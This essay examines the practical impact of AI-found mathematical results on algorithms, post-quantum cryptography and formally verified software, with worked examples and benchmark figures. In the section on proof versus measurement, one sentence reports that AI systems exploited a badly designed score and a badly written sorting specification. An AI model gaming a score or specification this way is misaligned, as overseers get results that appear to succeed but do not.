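The exponent of a matrix multiplication algorithm describes how the number of steps grows as matrices get very large, so at practical sizes a large constant factor can outweigh a smaller exponent. If a new method takes 10^10 × n^2.25 steps to multiply two n × n matrices and Strassen's takes n^2.807, the new method is faster only when n^0.557 is greater than 10^10, which means n above about 10^18. A matrix of that size has 10^36 entries, far more than all the world's computers could store.

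The figure of 10^10 is invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Constant in the new method | Rows needed before it beats Strassen's |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 million | 60 billion |
| 10 billion | 9 × 10^17 |

The matrices in large language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. At 10,000 rows, the constant would have to be below about 170. Even Strassen's method is uncommon in AI software because it moves more data through memory, it loses some accuracy to rounding, and graphics chips have circuits built for the textbook method. According to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, Scientific American reported on 1 December that mathematicians consider the algorithms behind the 9/4 result too impractical to use today.

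AI might shrink these constants. Within five days, Sernau and his colleagues had shortened the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a factor of about 220. But even if a constant of 10^10 shrank by the same factor, the new method would still need matrices with about 6 × 10^13 rows.

For some of the other new algorithms, the advantage is small even if we ignore the constants. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and Root.cz reports that OpenAI's takes about n√log n. For a million measurements, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so with equal constants the new method would be about 4.5 times as fast. If its constant were ten times larger, it would be faster only for signals with more than 2^100 measurements.

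Fortnow also lists a new method for the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. It takes about 2^(0.49n) steps for n numbers, compared with about 2^(0.5n) for a method from the 1970s. For 100 numbers, the new method takes about half as many steps, an advantage that a slightly more complicated program could easily lose.

In late October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the 1999 assumption that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had used it to argue that other problems have no fast algorithms, and those arguments would now lose their support. But Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly makes no claim in its paper about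 solving such puzzles in practice.

The two announcements came within hours of each other. The same thing happened on 23 November, when both companies released proofs of a conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of arithmetic circuits (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). If either company had not existed, the other would have published at about the same time, so neither can have changed the date much. We can't infer from this how long people would have needed without AI.

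### Linear programming

A linear program is a problem of making some total as large or as small as possible within limits. Suppose a workshop earns £30 for each table and £20 for each chair. It can make at most three tables and three chairs a day, and no more than four items in total. Plotted as (tables, chairs), the possible plans fill a five-sided shape with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3). At least one corner is always a best plan, and here the best is three tables and one chair, which earns £110. Airlines and oil refineries solve the same kind of problem with thousands or millions of variables.

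The simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the total as it goes. From (0, 0) it can go to (3, 0), worth £90, and then to (3, 1). Kalai (2018) calls it one of the most successful algorithms in mathematics, but mathematicians have struggled to explain why it works so well.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knew how many steps apart two corners could be. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that with n limits and d variables, n − d steps are enough to get from any corner to any other. The workshop has two variables and five limits, counting the two that rule out negative numbers of tables and chairs, so Hirsch's formula allows three steps, and two are enough. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it needed only 5% more steps than the formula allows. Researchers then turned to the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the number of steps needed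 never grows faster than some fixed polynomial in n and d.

Kalai recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). In July 2026, Black and Xue were still studying what a proof would have to look like (*Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, 2026). On 24 November, OpenAI released a disproof showing that, for some shapes in very high dimensions, the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial.

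Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, had not read the proof when she wrote *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but she believed the claim because it came with Lean code. She says the result has limited practical relevance. An AI system told her that the smallest shape in OpenAI's construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. More importantly, real simplex software does not move from one exact corner to the next. Among many other tricks, it shifts the limits slightly, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. The disproof therefore helps to justify what programmers were already doing.

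OpenAI's other claim about linear programming sounds more practical. The company says its model found a strongly polynomial algorithm, which mathematicians had wanted for decades. The number of arithmetic operations such an algorithm performs is bounded by a polynomial that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Adding two numbers counts as one operation, however long they are. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, but the number of operations it performs can grow with the number of digits in the data. The same is true of the ancient method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which generally takes more divisions when the numbers are longer.

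The distinction matters most for data with extremely long numbers. Commercial software typically stores each number with about 16 digits, so it has little to gain from a guarantee that covers numbers with 16 million digits. We also can't infer from a worst-case guarantee how quickly the algorithm would plan an airline's timetable, and competing algorithms have been tuned for decades. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, at the end of November, software had checked the proofs but no person had. OpenAI had also not said how much computing time the proofs took or how much its researchers steered the model.

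People might have found a strongly polynomial algorithm fairly soon without OpenAI. In February Natura (2026) proved that short routes between corners always exist if the routes may also cut across the shape in certain directions. Natura pointed out that an algorithm that finds routes this short would be strongly polynomial. But finding a short route is often much harder than proving that one exists, so this result doesn't show that people were close to finding such an algorithm.

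Khachiyan's theorem is the closest precedent. INFORMS's *Revisiting “The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979”* (2026) recalls that the Guardian and the New York Times misled readers about its impact. The ellipsoid method was much slower than the simplex method on ordinary problems. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a different polynomial-time method that was fast in practice, and commercial software now uses its descendants alongside the simplex method. If OpenAI's algorithm follows the same pattern, it could lead to something useful within a few years, though probably not the algorithm in the paper. Karmarkar, however, had more room to improve on existing methods than anyone has today.

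### Testing whether a number is prime

Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis also bears on an algorithm, and in this case we can calculate how much the theorem helps.

Encryption software often needs large prime numbers. It finds them by picking random numbers and testing each one, usually with the Miller–Rabin test. To test 13, the software writes 13 − 1 as 4 × 3, chooses a base such as 2, and raises it to the power 3, which gives 8. It then squares 8 to get 64, which leaves remainder 12 on division by 13. For any odd prime p, the sequence of remainders either starts with 1 or contains p − 1, which is 12 here. For 21, the software writes 21 − 1 as 4 × 5 and starts with 2^5 = 32, which leaves remainder 11 on division by 21. Squaring 11 gives 121, which leaves 16. The sequence doesn't start with 1 or contain 20, so 21 is not prime.

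A number that isn't prime can still pass with at most a quarter of the bases. If a program tries 64 random bases, the chance that such a number passes every time is at most (1/4)^64, or 2^−128.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis, if true, removes even this small chance of error. It implies that every odd number n that isn't prime fails the test with some base no larger than 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm, so trying every base up to that limit gives a certain answer. For a number with 2,048 binary digits, ln n is about 1,420, so the limit is about 4 million. Trying all of those bases takes about 63,000 times as much work as trying 64 random ones, and the error it removes is already far less likely than a hardware fault.

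Theorists didn't need the hypothesis either, because in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a polynomial-time primality test that is always right and relies on no unproved assumptions. One of the most famous theorems in mathematics has therefore made valid an old test that hardly anyone has a reason to run.

### Letting AI search for faster programs

Google DeepMind has approached the same kind of problem differently. Its systems generate many candidate methods, and a program scores each one.

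AlphaTensor, from 2022, treated the search for matrix multiplication methods as a game. Each move added one multiplication, and the aim was to complete a correct method in as few moves as possible. Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. When DeepMind instead rewarded the system for speed on a particular chip, AlphaTensor found methods that multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual ones on that chip.

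AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on programs of almost any kind. A language model proposes changes to a program, another program runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Kasanmascheff contrasts this with OpenAI's October result, which concerns how the amount of computation grows across matrices of all sizes. Applying the 48-multiplication method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices lowers Strassen's exponent only from 2.807 to 2.792.

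AlphaEvolve's more valuable results were inside Google. The company reported that a new scheduling rule for its data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to use the new version in a future chip. A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one piece of AI training code 23% faster, which cut training time for Google's Gemini models by 1%. The bottleneck formula implies that this code took up only about 5% of training time. All these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't easily check them.

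Other groups have since built similar systems. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, released in September 2025, aims to find good programs with far fewer attempts. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, also trains the language model during the search. Its developers reported code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best human entry in a competition.

### Proof or cheap measurement?

Most of these gains did not depend on formal proof. Google could test a scheduling rule on records of past workloads and time training code by running it. The 48-multiplication method did need an exact check, but this only requires expanding some algebra, which computers could do decades ago. AlphaEvolve's savings would therefore count as a cascade only if mathematical training had made its language model a better programmer, and the savings can't show whether it did.

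The chip circuit is a partial exception. A company can't repair a circuit after manufacturing it, and timing a new design doesn't show that it always produces the correct output. Google therefore required verification that AlphaEvolve's version still worked correctly. Without such checks, engineers would have been much less willing to accept a machine's changes to a circuit they had heavily optimised.

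Measurement has weaknesses that proof doesn't share. A scheduling rule that works well on last month's jobs may do badly on next month's. AI systems can also exploit a badly designed score, as they exploited the badly written specification for sorting. And timing programs can't establish that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent, because that is a claim about every possible method.

The two approaches might work best together. Programmers who use Strassen's method usually apply it only to the first few divisions of a large matrix, then switch to the textbook method for the small blocks. They find the best point to switch by timing the program. An AI system could make many such adjustments to one of OpenAI's new algorithms. If the result beat existing software on standard test problems, that would be good evidence that a new theorem had sped up computing within months instead of decades.

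People who want faster software can wait to see whether anyone turns a theoretical algorithm into a working program. Designers of encryption systems have less time, because they rely on certain calculations being slow and have to replace a system before an attacker has a program that does those calculations quickly.

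## Cryptography: AI results and the response to them

RSA depends on factoring large numbers staying slow. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web, relies on a similar problem. If you start with 3, keep multiplying by 3, and write down only the remainder after dividing by 17, the fourth number is 13. Calculating that is easy, but someone who sees only the 13 has to work out that it came fourth. Elliptic-curve systems use points on a curve instead of numbers, and the secret position has dozens of digits. For the common 256-bit curves, the best published attacks on ordinary computers take about 2^128 steps.

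Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. People trust these systems because experts have attacked them for decades without success, so a single new algorithm can weaken systems already in use, with no laboratory work at all. (Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't do this to RSA, because knowing how primes are spread out doesn't reveal which two of them someone multiplied.)

Some attacks do need new hardware. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would break both RSA and elliptic curves on a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster. Nobody has built one large enough, but cryptographers have spent years developing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. They can't wait until the machine exists, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

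Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher, put this as a rule. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and an attack is z years away, there is a problem whenever x + y is greater than z. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, the replacement takes 5 years, and the attack is 15 years away. Records the hospital sends just before it finishes the replacement will be readable 10 years too early. A theorem that lowers z can therefore matter long before anyone carries out an attack.

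### Lattices with and without structure

The main replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem is easier to see as a set of equations with small errors. Suppose the secret is x = 4 and y = 7, and we again keep only remainders on division by 17. The owner publishes two equations about the secret, each off by 1:

```
3x + 5y ≈ 14    (the true value is 13)
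6x + 2y ≈ 3     (the true value is 4)
```

Treating these equations as exact gives the wrong answer, x = 3 and y = 1. With a few more equations, an attacker could find the secret by trying all 289 possible pairs. But a common version of the real system has 768 unknowns and uses remainders after division by 3,329, and no known method solves it in a practical time. The problem of finding the secret is called learning with errors (LWE), and it amounts to finding the grid point closest to a given point.

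In an unstructured lattice system, all the coefficients are random, so 768 equations in 768 unknowns require 589,824 random numbers. A structured system can fill the same table of coefficients with nine blocks, each determined by a first row of 256 random numbers, for a total of 2,304. In a smaller block with first row (a, b, c, d), for example, the next row would be (−d, a, b, c). Agreeing on a key with a structured system still takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic curve (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*).

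In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two standards that use structured lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which show who sent a message or a software update.

The pattern in the table makes these systems efficient, but it also gives attackers something extra to exploit. Cryptographers were arguing about this before AI systems contributed anything. In a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog, Daniel Bernstein, a long-standing critic of ML-KEM, quoted the official security analysis of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM. According to that analysis, the best known attacks did not use the pattern.

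### HAWK

The first AI result to remove a scheme from consideration came in July, against a proposed signature scheme called HAWK. It was the only lattice design among the nine candidates that NIST had moved to the third round of a competition in May (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK's public key is a disguised description of an ordinary grid, and its secret key is the transformation that removes the disguise.

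On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that its model Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK by exploiting a symmetry in the design. It also announced an improved attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, but only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. That attack needs the encrypted forms of about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, more than anyone could collect.

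According to Willison (2026), the model worked for 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. People chose the project and checked the results extensively, but otherwise they mainly encouraged the model to keep going and to look for something worth publishing.

HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack was published. The newsletter qtonicquantum points out that the designers had known about the attack since June, so they had weeks to check it. HAWK had been open to scrutiny since 2022 and had survived two rounds of expert review, which suggests that people might have needed much longer to find the attack. But Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that knowing a symmetry of HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, so human researchers were at least studying the right problem.

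No user had to change anything, because HAWK was never a standard. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, argues that the evaluation process worked as intended. Wetmore's employer sells security products, but the point is sound, since the competition is meant to find such flaws before adoption. If HAWK would otherwise have become a standard, finding the flaw early avoided the work of replacing it later.

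### The papers of 30 November

Anthropic published four more papers on lattices on 30 November, using results from unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some structured problems, including versions of LWE related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

The improvement is in how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the rows that generate each block. If an attack takes 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. The new algorithm is quasi-polynomial, so its number of steps grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. If it took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, the same doubling would raise the number only from 2^64 to 2^81. Designers who hoped to stay ahead of quantum computers by lengthening the rows would therefore gain much less security than they expected.

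This formula leaves out most of the computation required. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who explains that the computation also grows exponentially with a power of the lattice's rank. The rank increases with the number of blocks. Root.cz reports that even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would withstand 2^1000 quantum operations. That number has 302 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

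Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He was referring to asymptotic security, and added that the algorithm was apparently impractical even on a large quantum computer. His later update says the effect on these systems may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the resources needed for higher rank.

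Anthropic also published Lean code for the main claims, which is more useful here than in most of mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal, the security engineer Keegan Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist.

In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for lattice problems that worried cryptographers for about a week, until other researchers found a mistake in its ninth step. In an online discussion that month, Dupuis, Robson and Srinivas (2024) considered formalizing such work, and Robson thought Lean was not yet equipped to reason about quantum algorithms. Two and a half years later, Anthropic released its Lean code with the papers. The code can't rule out the attack becoming practical, because that depends on algorithms nobody has found yet.

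The other three papers are better news for defenders. MeriTalk explains that they show how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another, and that they refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. If anyone who could break a system could also solve a second problem, and experts have failed to solve that problem for decades, their failure is evidence that the system is secure. Anthropic says the three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. It also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

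We learn more from an unsuccessful search when the searchers tried harder. A model's failure to find an attack on unstructured lattices is fairly reassuring after a year of computing time, but we learn very little from it after an afternoon. For this reason, independent reviewers asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

### What the reviewers advised

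The reviewers were the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry who organised themselves that weekend. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Several members of the group had seen those drafts, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

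The group described the resources the attack needs as "galactic" and said the attack fell far short of compromising the standards. It expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they could ever make the attack practical. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, considers the remaining gap very large, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

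Researchers at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of internet traffic, published their own analysis on 1 December. According to the summary in Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*, the new attack is far slower than existing ones at real key sizes and would need more resources than our galaxy contains. Thoughtworks adds that a machine with the billions of reliable quantum bits needed to run the attack could easily break RSA.

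This is why the group recommended continuing the move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Organisations that stopped would stay on RSA or elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also advised them to continue, and to design systems so that they can replace algorithms quickly. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the review group recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. It also wants NIST to standardise more systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST had already chosen one such backup, HQC, before the papers came out.

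The papers therefore had no technical effect on deployed systems, and institutions responded mostly with advice. A White House memo in June had already set deadlines for US agencies. They must switch their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035. The National Security Agency (NSA) had set out requirements for classified networks much earlier (NSA press release, 2022).

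Some of the political response came before anyone outside the briefings had read the papers. Rumours had circulated for days that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption, and hours before the release two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked afterwards why it had been left to people like him to reassure the public.

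### The discoveries nobody has published

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) connects this warning to the lattice papers. But a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use.

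What the companies found remains unconfirmed. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the algorithms the NSA singled out that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or significantly weaker than people thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, replies that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so an algorithm's absence from its list doesn't mean it is insecure. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla says it understands that there has been a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used system with ordinary computers, but that nobody has told it the details.

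int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) shares Valsorda's suspicion but acknowledges that no public paper explains the weakness. It also quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop using AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. Thezvi attributes the discoveries to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company answered the Wall Street Journal's questions. Two days after the warning, there was still no published attack to assess.

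Companies nevertheless acted on the government's advice. Eight of them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publicly backed it. Cloudflare moved its target for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*, and its chief executive said his briefing had nothing to do with the lattice papers. Mozilla decided to prefer a larger elliptic curve where post-quantum protection isn't available.

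If AI has weakened the encryption that most websites use, this would be a much larger cascade than the lattice papers. But without seeing the result, we can't tell how large the weakness is, how much of the work people did, or whether they would soon have found it without AI. The quick response shows only that the companies took the private briefings seriously.

### Fast discoveries and slow replacement

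In the published cases, new mathematics reached the people who needed it within weeks. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme less than two months after learning of the attack, and the review group assessed the lattice papers the day they came out. These delays are closer to the delay for Wald's ammunition tests than to the decades between Radon's work and the CT scanner.

Replacing encryption is much slower. Firefox has supported post-quantum key agreement since October 2024, but only 52% of the secure connections it starts use it, because many web servers don't support it yet. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019. Faster mathematics can shorten the time until an attack (z in Mosca's rule) without shortening the time needed to replace the encryption (y). Whether this helps defenders depends on who finds the attack first and whom they tell. HAWK fits Hilton's expectation that mathematical AI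 will favour defence, but only because Anthropic told the designers before it told everyone else.

Few other fields can react to a theorem this quickly. Publishing an algorithm can weaken an encryption system, because an opponent can use it, whereas publishing a theorem about steel doesn't weaken a bridge. Cryptographers can also reject a design because of one good attack, without building anything. Because stolen data can stay valuable for decades, people have reason to act on a small loss of confidence that would hardly matter in most industries.

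Cryptography therefore shows how a field can use these results, but it is a poor guide to how much other fields will gain. So far, the published AI work has removed one candidate replacement and strengthened the case for having more than one kind. The replacements require new code on a huge number of devices, and a mistake in that code could expose messages even if the mathematics is sound. For this reason, Firefox uses versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA whose code has been formally proved to implement the standards correctly.

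## Verified software and hardware: benefits, costs and AI-written proofs

Verified code like Firefox's is still rare. Until recently, people had to write the proofs largely by hand, and a proof could cost several times as much as the program. AI might lower that cost.

### The price of a verified operating system

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed to be the first complete proof for a general-purpose kernel. They specified what each request to the kernel should do, then proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow.

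The list of programs waiting for the processor is an example of why this is hard. A specification can treat it as a plain list, but C code might store it as a chain of records, each holding the memory addresses of its two neighbours. The code works only if going one record forward and then one back always returns to the same place. A fact like this, which holds before and after every operation, is called an invariant. Any part of the kernel that writes to memory could break the chain by accident, so the researchers had to show that no part does. They proved more than 150 invariants, which took most of the effort.

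Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, of which nine went into general tools and libraries and 11 into work specific to seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, says the proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. At 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, a program of a million lines would need almost 1,500 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel to take only 6 person-years, but that is still far too slow for ordinary software.

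Verification found 144 defects in seL4's C code, in addition to the 16 that students and other developers had found before it began in earnest. For customers with very strict requirements, the proof was also cheap. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that certifying software to a high security standard costs $10,000 per line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million and give less assurance than the proof.

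If its assumptions hold, the proof guarantees that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. In 2009, the proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, start-up code and cache handling all worked correctly. Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the machine code matches the C code, and another that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what. As the blog microkerneldude explains, the machine-code proof means that users no longer have to trust the compiler, though they still have to trust the hardware.

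### Compilers, cryptography and chips

Another way to deal with untrustworthy compilers is to verify the compiler. Xavier Leroy's CompCert turns C programs into machine instructions and comes with a proof that the instructions do what the C program does. In 2009 Leroy estimated that the work took about three person-years.

Researchers at the University of Utah later tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with different compilers and ran the results, and if the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In a passage quoted on the seL4 project's website, they report that every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, where much of the optimisation happens. They found no such bugs in CompCert after about six years of processor time. Csmith had found errors in parts of earlier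 CompCert versions that the proof didn't cover. This is unusually good evidence that verification works, because the researchers could compare CompCert with ordinary compilers that do the same job.

Cryptographic code is well suited to verification because it is short, a published standard can serve as the specification, and testing is unlikely to find some of its bugs. A mistake in carrying a digit might affect one input in 2^64, which random tests would practically never hit but an attacker might construct. Firefox has used code from the verified library HACL* since 2017, and Chrome uses elliptic-curve arithmetic from a verified code generator called Fiat Cryptography. Microsoft's engineers are rewriting SymCrypt in Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors, and a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean. According to de Moura, the engineers keep optimising the code for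 particular chips, so someone has to adapt the proofs after each rewrite. All of these proofs show only that the code calculates what the standard prescribes, not that the encryption scheme is hard to break.

Chip makers turned to proof after Intel set aside $475 million to replace Pentium processors that sometimes divided wrongly. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, noticed the error in 1994 while calculating with prime numbers. The processor gave 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, for example. It looked up parts of each answer in a table, and five entries were missing. Intel estimated that only one random division in nine billion would go wrong, so ordinary testing could easily miss the problem.

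Intel and its competitor AMD then began to prove that their arithmetic circuits were correct. For the Core i7, released in 2008, Intel's engineers relied mainly on formal verification for the part of the chip that carries out instructions, and dropped the usual testing of that part. They estimated that this took about 20 person-years. These proofs cover only the design, so they can't rule out manufacturing faults. They also cover the results of instructions but not their timing. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that steal data by measuring such timing, and chips with thoroughly verified arithmetic were vulnerable.

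### Where bugs remain after a proof

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems. A distributed system runs on several computers and has to stay consistent even when one fails or the network loses a message. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or lost data.

Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, one proof relied on the network never delivering the same message twice, but the unverified layer sent messages by a method that can deliver duplicates. Three other bugs were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered.

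These were research prototypes, so 16 is not a good estimate of the number of bugs in a commercial product. The location of the bugs is more informative, because it suggests where to test. Fonseca's group wrote a tool that tests mainly the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it found 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The seL4 developers still test the parts that their proof assumes are correct.

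### Letting AI write the proof

Klein and colleagues estimate that a second verified kernel would take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. If AI wrote the proof with no human effort, the work would fall by three quarters, to 2 person-years. Only developers who would have verified their kernel anyway would save that effort. Others would do as much work as before, but their kernel would now be verified.

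AI systems write these proofs in a loop. The system submits a proof, or a program with a proof, and the checker either accepts it or returns an error, for example that it couldn't confirm a step. The system reads the error, repairs the proof and submits it again.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give an example in which the program reverses the digits of a number. The program keeps the digits it hasn't used yet in `cur` and the answer so far in `res`. In each round it moves the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res`:

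| `cur` | `res` |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

A test can confirm that 123 becomes 321, but the proof has to cover about four billion possible inputs. The AI system therefore has to find an invariant, which here is that starting from any row and moving the remaining digits of `cur` across always gives the same answer. The first row gives the correct answer by definition, and in the last row `cur` has no digits left, so `res` must be the correct answer. The proof also has to show that the program returns 0 for inputs such as 1,999,999,999, whose reversal is too large for its 32-bit numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 found the invariant by itself and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes. The checker accepted its third attempt.

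Serbanuta and colleagues also measured how much the loop helps. They took the 50 problems with the longest known proofs from VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, and gave them to Opus 5.5 in the benchmark's original format. The model proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Single-attempt scores, which many earlier studies reported, are therefore a poor measure of what a model can do with a checker.

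### How far the scores have risen

In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and gave nine models up to five attempts on most of the tasks they tested. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass many small steps to an automatic solver, which makes proofs shorter. Verus is for Rust programs, whose numbers have a limited size, so a proof must also show that no calculation exceeds that limit. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

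VERINA, a smaller benchmark, has 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores code, specifications and proofs separately. When Zhe Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Verina* (2025), they reported that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and good specifications for 52.3%, but valid proofs for only 4.9%. By May 2026, the system in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) had produced both code and proof for 176 of the 189 tasks (93%).

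In October, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that they had proved or disproved all 189 statements. They used an ordinary Anthropic model with no extra training. Their software lets the model hand parts of a proof to copies of itself, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. The same system proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students.

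The highest 2026 scores on five benchmarks show where the difficulty now lies:

| Benchmark | Task | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Prove or refute 189 statements about small programs | 100% |
| VeriContest | Prove 1,007 contest programs correct | 100% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | Fill in 849 proofs from eight existing systems | 94% |
| Vero | Write and verify 43 collections of modules | 63% |
| AEGIS | Prove 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs | 53% |

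The VeriContest result comes from Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for Asymptotic, which builds verification tools. Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems that the 1,007 problems required, in about 35 hours for $1,792. When a cheaper model tried each theorem first and Opus attempted only the ones left unproved, the recorded cost fell to $643. Proofs in another language had been public since May, so Opus may have seen some of the invariants, but nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before.

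The AEGIS score probably understates what AI can do. Ganguly and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per statement, compared with three hours in the VeriContest run. AI also wrote the statements, so some of the 943 that the system failed to prove may be false. The system proved 84% of statements about unusual inputs, but only 31% of explicit contracts, which set out what a program requires and what it guarantees.

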